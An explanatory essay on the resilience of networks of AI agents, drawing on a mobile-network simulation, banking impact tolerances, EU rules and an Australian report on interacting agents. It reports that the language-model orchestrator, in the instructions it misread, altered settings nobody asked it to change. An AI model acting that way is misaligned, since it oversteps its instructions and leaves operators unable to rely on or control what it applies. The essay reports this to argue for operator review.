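Before a phone can use a mobile network, it exchanges control messages, called signalling, with a base station. In a signalling storm, phones send connection requests faster than the network's servers can process them. A crowd leaving a stadium or an attacker who controls many devices can cause one. Phones that get no answer try again and add to the load.

Chatzimiltis, Boloursaz Mashhadi and colleagues (2026) simulated such storms in *From Reactive to Agentic Resilience*. In their model, a phone tries up to five times, giving up on each attempt after one second, and extra servers come online one at a time. Three layers share control of the network.

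| Layer | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator (language model) | When the operator gives an instruction | Turns the instruction into standing limits, such as a minimum number of servers |
| Site agent (language model) | About every 8 to 28 seconds, depending on the model | Judges whether a storm is an attack, and plans capacity for events on a calendar |
| Fast loop (conventional program) | At least once a second | Sets the number of servers and drops suspected attack traffic |

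The site agent writes its decisions to a shared record. The fast loop reads the latest complete version and never waits for a new one, so a slow or failed agent cannot delay the loop.

In the main test, an attack came first, and then a crowd of 83,664 left a football match at Wembley. The calendar listed the match as not sold out, but the site agent had to estimate the attendance itself. The ideal reserve was 13 of the 16 available servers. The resilience score in the table reflects how well the service held up in each storm and how quickly it recovered. Some of the server averages are derived from the paper's efficiency figures.

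| Controller | Resilience score | Average servers online |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 servers always on | 99% | 16 |
| Program that reacts to load | 68% | 2.6 |
| Fixed rules without a calendar | 71% | 2.8 |
| Site agent on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86% | 3.5 |
| Site agent on GPT-5.4 Mini | 90% | 4.2 |

The reactive program failed because servers take time to start. Suppose they start one at a time and each takes five seconds. The crowd makes about 279 requests a second and one server handles about 29, so the network needs ten servers to keep up. If it has one server when the crowd arrives and only then begins adding others, the tenth comes online 45 seconds later. By then about 6,100 requests are waiting, even without retries. To have all 13 servers ready when the crowd arrives, the network must begin 12 × 5 = 60 seconds earlier. Chatzimiltis and colleagues prove that no tuning of a reactive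 program can prevent a backlog when a sudden surge exceeds the capacity online and servers take time to start.

This is good evidence for planning ahead, but weaker evidence for using a language model to do it. The fixed rules, which had no calendar, treated the crowd as an attack and rejected 14% of legitimate phones. A simple rule with a calendar might have done nearly as well as the language models. If it had counted all 90,000 seats at Wembley as full, it would have reserved about 14 servers. The language models had a clearer advantage at half-empty stadiums, where such a rule would reserve far too many servers, although the models also overestimated some of those crowds.

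The results also depended heavily on the model. Only 35% of legitimate phones connected when the site agent was the small, older GPT-4o Mini, compared with almost all of them when it was GPT-5.4 Mini. An operator who changes the model therefore has to test the whole system again.

The agents could not plan for conditions they had no information about. In a further test, the network's servers shared their processors with other work and slowed down when most of them were busy. The site agent reserved the same 13 servers as before, and its score for the event fell from 98% to 76%. Like the factory's connection, the reserve had looked sufficient based on the information the agent had.

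The orchestrator made a different kind of error. The researchers gave it 40 new free-text instructions, and with the better model it interpreted 94% of them exactly right. In all the rest, it changed something nobody had asked it to change. The lower layers apply its directives without review, so an operator might want to approve them first.

### Why loops of similar speed fight

The simulation kept the three layers at different speeds and did not test what happens when the speeds are close. An example with invented figures shows the danger. Suppose a control loop measures a shortage of servers and overcorrects by 20%. If the shortage is 10, it adds 12 servers, then removes slightly more than the surplus of 2, and soon settles. Now suppose a second, identical loop measures the same shortage at the same moment. Together they add 24 servers, which leaves a surplus of 14, and both then remove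 too many.

The table shows the shortage after each step, where a negative number means a surplus. In the last column, the second loop acts at step 1 and then at every fifth step.

| Step | One loop | Two loops at the same speed | Second loop five times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −14 | −14 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −27.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 38.4 | 0.1 |
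| 5 | 0 | −53.8 | 0 |

One loop acting alone multiplies the error by −0.2 at each step, but two together multiply it by −1.4, so each loop would pass a test on its own and the pair would fail. When the second loop is slower, the first has time to finish, leaving almost no error for the second to correct.

How much slower the second loop has to be depends on how long a correction takes to show. If new servers take a minute to start, a loop that checks again after ten seconds still detects a shortage and requests more. It would have to wait longer than a minute or count the servers already requested.

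Different speeds do not resolve a conflict between goals. Chatzimiltis and colleagues also simulated three sites whose operator first told the whole network to save money and then told the stadium site to protect its service. In all five runs, the orchestrator followed the more specific instruction at the stadium. A residential site stayed under the general order, ran on one server and connected only 75% of its legitimate phones. Because that site was doing what the operator had asked, the remedy would have been a limit on how far any site may cut its service.

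### Impact tolerances in British banking

Banking regulators have written limits of this kind into law. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational Resilience Requirements*, in force since March 2022, require a British bank to identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, defined as the maximum tolerable level of disruption to that service. The bank must set the tolerance at the first point where disruption would endanger the bank itself or, for the largest banks, the stability of the UK's financial system. A second regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, also asks when disruption would cause clients "intolerable harm", according to ACT Wiki's *Impact tolerance*.

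The binding rules are short, and the Prudential Regulation Authority explains what it expects in a longer statement. An important business service has identifiable users outside the firm, so making payments could qualify but running the payroll could not. Internal work still counts as part of a service if the service depends on it. In the regulator's example, a trade cannot go ahead until the risk department clears it, so the clearance is part of the service. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that checks payments for fraud would be part of the payment service if no payment can go through without that check.

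Every tolerance must include a length of time, and a bank can add other measures, such as the number of interrupted transactions. The tolerance must hold even at the busiest times. The bank must assume that a disruption will happen, without considering its cause or likelihood. This suits AI agents, whose failures are hard to foresee. A tolerance also applies to each disruption separately, whereas a service-level objective adds up all the failures in a period. In the earlier example, the single 43-minute outage would breach a 30-minute tolerance, but the 43 short ones would not.

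Whether a bank stays within its tolerance for disruption can depend on how the requirement defines the end of a disruption. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 payments an hour, can process 15,000, and has a tolerance of four hours. If its systems stop for two hours, 20,000 payments pile up. After the restart, it can process 5,000 extra payments an hour, so the backlog takes another four hours to clear. The bank has stayed within its tolerance if the disruption ends when payments resume, but not if it ends when the backlog is cleared. Under the second definition, the systems can be down for at most an hour and 20 minutes.

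A bank must be able to stay within its tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The Prudential Regulation Authority says this applies whether or not the bank relies on other companies, so a failure by its AI supplier is no excuse. The regulator also accepts that keeping a service running can be worse than suspending it, for example when the bank cannot be sure that its data are correct. An agent that makes plausible errors creates this uncertainty. If the tolerance measured only downtime, the bank would be under pressure to restart the service too early.

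The rules apply to one firm at a time. The regulator expects a bank to consider what happens if several of its own services fail together because they share resources, but a bank knows little about its competitors' plans. Suppose ten banks run agents on the same model, and each plans to switch to the same reserve supplier, which has room for only three. Each bank could pass its own test, but seven would fail in a real outage.

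In an April 2025 report on AI, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, warned firms and supervisors that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. It also warned that reliance on a few AI providers could make an outage at one of them a problem for the whole system. The report set no limit on the use of any model.

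### European rules for suppliers and AI systems

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It prescribes more of the method than the British rules, which set an outcome and leave most of the method to the firm. Firms must keep a register of their contracts for digital services and report major incidents. Contracts for critical functions must contain measurable service levels and give the firm a right to inspect the supplier. Before signing one, a firm must consider whether it would become too dependent on a single supplier, though the Act sets no maximum share.

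A financial firm remains fully responsible for its legal duties even if a supplier causes a failure. European authorities can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial sector and oversee it directly, which gives them a view across many firms that no single bank has. A company that provides AI agents to a bank would normally count as a supplier of digital services, but the company behind a customer's own shopping agent would not, because it has no contract with the bank.

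The EU's AI Act applies its resilience requirement to the AI system instead of the firm's service. Article 15 will require the provider of a high-risk system to make it "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. The article lists backup plans as one remedy. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also guard against biased outputs that return as inputs.

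The duty still applies to one system and its provider. Three agents from different providers could each be built to withstand errors from the others, yet together behave like the two control loops above. Each provider could show that its own system corrects errors well, but the article doesn't require anyone to test all three together. The article also covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as judging a person's creditworthiness, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that books hotels.

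### Agents that belong to several companies

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources addresses this gap in its August 2026 report on interacting agents, which examines who can act on each kind of failure. When several companies share an environment under agreed rules, some controls belong to each company, some to the agreement between them and some to the infrastructure they all use.

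One of its examples resembles the stale reading in the factory case. A company mistakenly sets its purchasing agent's spending limit at $20,000 and corrects it to $10,000 several days into a negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The company could have prevented this by making the agent check again before committing. Once the seller has accepted, the company needs a cooling-off period or a dispute process, which only the shared rules can provide.

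In another example, control loops conflict across companies. Shopping agents all move to the cheapest seller, the seller raises its price in response to the demand, and the agents all move to the next one. No company in this market can slow the others down. The report suggests a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction, along with automatic pauses when too many agents act alike.

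Companies also need a common vocabulary. Two agents can exchange a correctly formatted message with a "deadline" field that one may interpret as the time to send the goods and the other as the time to receive them. The National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* advises organisations to agree on safeguards, monitoring and points of escalation before their agents meet.

On the open internet there may be no agreement, and then no operator can stop a failure that spreads across platforms. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted a shared system to prevent harm. A company can also enter this situation without noticing, for example when it designs a service for human customers who then begin to send agents in their place.

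The report surveys risks and possible controls but makes no policy recommendations. It states that its coverage is selective and that some of the dangers it describes in open environments have not yet appeared at scale.

### An illustrative requirement

None of these texts sets a numerical limit for a network of agents from several companies. For the booking network, such a requirement might read as follows (all numbers are invented):

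| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Service | A traveller can book a room and pays for it once. |
| Recovery time | After any disruption, bookings return to at least 80% of the normal rate within one hour. The companies correct every wrong or unfinished payment within four hours. |
| Spread | A fault that starts in one company's agents affects no more than 100 bookings at the other companies. |
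| Dependence on one model | No more than 60% of bookings depend on the same model. If any model fails, the others can carry 80% of the normal rate. |
| Speed | An agent changes a price or a holding time at most once every ten minutes, except to stop harm. |
| Suspension | If the companies cannot tell which payments are correct, they stop taking new ones, even if they miss the recovery time. |

A limit on how far a fault may spread also limits how long companies have to stop it. If the limit is 100 bookings at other companies and a faulty inventory agent affects ten a minute, the companies have ten minutes to stop it. A duty engineer who needs 15 minutes to log in is too slow, so the companies would need an automatic circuit breaker.

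The rule on models needs both of its parts. Suppose the network takes 1,000 bookings an hour, 600 through one model and 400 through another. If the first model fails, the second has to carry 800, twice its normal load. Without spare capacity on the second model, the network would drop to 40% of its normal rate, even though it had kept within the 60% limit. The companies would also have to tell one another which models their agents use, because two products with different names may run on the same model.

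The speed rule would also cause problems if it applied to every update. A hotel that sells its last room to a walk-in guest must be able to report this at once. The limit therefore covers only settings that other agents react to by changing their own, not facts such as the number of free rooms.

### Who could test it, and who would answer

A company could not test this requirement alone, because it can only guess how its partners' agents would behave. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a better option, a shared test environment that every company must join with its real agents. The testers could switch off one model and time the recovery, or have the inventory agent report rooms that do not exist and count the bookings affected. They could use the agents' logs to check whether the speed limit was met.

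The booking platform could run these tests because it sees the most traffic, but it would be judging its own service. An independent tester would have less reason to be lenient, though the companies would have to trust it with their agents. Financial law has a model for sharing the work. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, authorities can require important firms to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems, and several firms that depend on one supplier may test it together.

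A few successful exercises are limited evidence. A network that exceeds its limits in 14% of disruptions of the kind tested would still pass 20 exercises in a row about one time in 20. Simulations cost less, so the companies could run them far more often and use the joint exercises to check whether they are realistic.

When the network fails anyway, the banking approach makes the firm that offers the service responsible to the customer, whichever supplier failed. In the booking network, the platform would refund the traveller at once and then recover the money from its partners if the contract allowed it. The traveller would not have to find out which agent caused the double charge, a task that may be impossible if all the agents followed their instructions.

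The companies would still need evidence to divide the cost. The Australian report proposes that each company sign the records of its own agents' actions and add them to a log that nobody can secretly change. A signature does not prove that an action happened, but it prevents the company from later giving a different account. Erman and colleagues' reliability profile would specify which records each company should keep. They also propose that a partner share only a short summary of what it promised and did, so that it need not reveal how its systems work.

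This arrangement puts a heavy burden on the customer-facing firm, which may have little power over a large model supplier. A small hotel platform cannot demand to inspect a company that serves millions of other customers. Regulators can help correct this imbalance by overseeing critical suppliers directly, as they do in European finance, but most sectors have no such oversight.

A compensation rule also fails when the victims are not customers. If shopping agents from a thousand companies destabilise a market, each contributes a tiny part and no single firm provides the service that breaks down. Compensation also comes too late to help. Someone needs the authority to slow or disconnect agents during the event, and that authority would have to be assigned by law.

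### Do such rules reward paperwork?

Critics can object that written requirements lead companies to produce documents rather than improve resilience. British banks set their own tolerances, so a bank that fears an outage has a reason to choose a generous tolerance. It can also test itself against easy scenarios and draw a map of its suppliers that is out of date within months. A network operator could keep every record in its profile while its agents make poor decisions. Compliance work could even reduce resilience if it takes engineers away from fixing faults.

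The objection is strongest against rules that require a description or a process, as the reliability profile and much of the European regulation do. Complete records prove that an agent noted the age of its data, but not that the age limit was sensible.

A rule that specifies a result is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. Once a bank has declared that its payments will never stop for more than four hours, any real outage publicly tests that claim. The rules also limit how generous a figure the bank can choose, because it must set the tolerance at the point where further disruption becomes dangerous, and the supervisor can dispute its judgement. The written limit is still useful, because without it nobody could say whether a five-hour outage was a breach.

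This reply depends on supervisors checking, and they could do so by choosing the scenario themselves, giving little notice and publishing the recovery time they measured. For rare events, however, even a strict supervisor can judge only from exercises, and a company can learn to do well in exercises. Researchers could use outage records to help determine whether impact tolerances have made British banks more resilient. They could compare how long similar disruptions lasted before and after March 2022, and check whether the banks with the strictest tolerances recovered faster.
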